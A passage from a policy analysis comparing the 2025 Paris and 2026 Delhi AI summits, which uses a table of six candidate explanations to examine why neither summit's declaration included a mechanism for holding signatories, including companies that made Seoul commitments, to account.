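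DFRLab does not really dispute this. In the same article, it calls a declaration "only as good as its follow-through" and asks for measurable indicators, though it looks to the UN's Global Dialogue to supply them.

Each vague declaration also lowers expectations and makes the next one look normal. Before the Delhi declaration came out, analysts thought concrete commitments were unlikely, partly because of the vague promises at previous summits, according to Daily Sabah. The process Russell hopes for depends on somebody returning to the first commitments, and the hosts in Delhi had just let an earlier set lapse.

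### Paris and Delhi compared

Six explanations are plausible for at least one of the two summits. The table tests each against both:

| Explanation | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US opposition | Weak. The US refused to sign, and the other governments still agreed no review | Plausible. India knew that Washington rejected global governance |
| Host interest | Good. France was courting investors, and a leading organiser dismissed catastrophic risk | Good. India wanted investment and prestige, but had no Seoul signatory to protect |
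| No continuing body | Good. Nobody was responsible for the Seoul deadline | Good. India had co-chaired Paris but had no duty to follow up |
| Company leverage | Possible, with no direct evidence | Possible, with no direct evidence |
| Changed agenda | Partial. The organisers had a stocktake in their plans but not in the statement | Good for the silence about Seoul, poor for the lack of checks on India's own projects |
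| Fear of losing signatories | Weak. France kept wording that the Americans disliked | Good but circumstantial. The declaration avoids the reported objections |

The lack of a continuing body and the hosts' own interests are the explanations that fit both summits best. They reinforce each other, because a host that doesn't want to raise old promises can easily avoid them if nobody else is responsible for raising them.

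Two summits are too few to separate causes that were present at both, but Seoul provides a third case. Its agenda centred on safety, its hosts were keen on the subject, and the Biden administration supported the work. Companies still signed a text that named no one to judge compliance and set no consequence for failing to comply. The Trump administration and the broader agendas therefore cannot be the original reason the summits lack an accountability mechanism. They may well explain why later hosts did not add one, and why the Seoul deadline passed with so little comment at two successive summits.

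#### One refusal and one endorsement

The United States refused the Paris statement and endorsed the Delhi declaration, but neither contained a mechanism for holding signatories to their commitments. The US refusal in Paris does not explain this by itself, since the mechanism was still missing in Delhi when the US signed. The refusal also freed the remaining governments in Paris from having to satisfy Washington, yet they did not adopt a mechanism.

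The comparison does not rule out that American opposition made a difference. Governments often leave out a clause because they expect a powerful country to reject it, and the resulting text looks the same as if they had no interest in the clause. France may have softened its text in January 2025 in the hope of an American signature, which it did not get. India may have done the same a year later and got one. If so, the American position shaped both texts, even though the United States signed only India's.

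The comparison also does not show how Washington would respond to a modest proposal. No government is known to have asked the American delegation in Paris or Delhi to accept a public list of which companies had kept their own promises. Kratsios's speech suggests that he would reject a list kept by a new international body, but he might accept one in which each government reported on its own companies.
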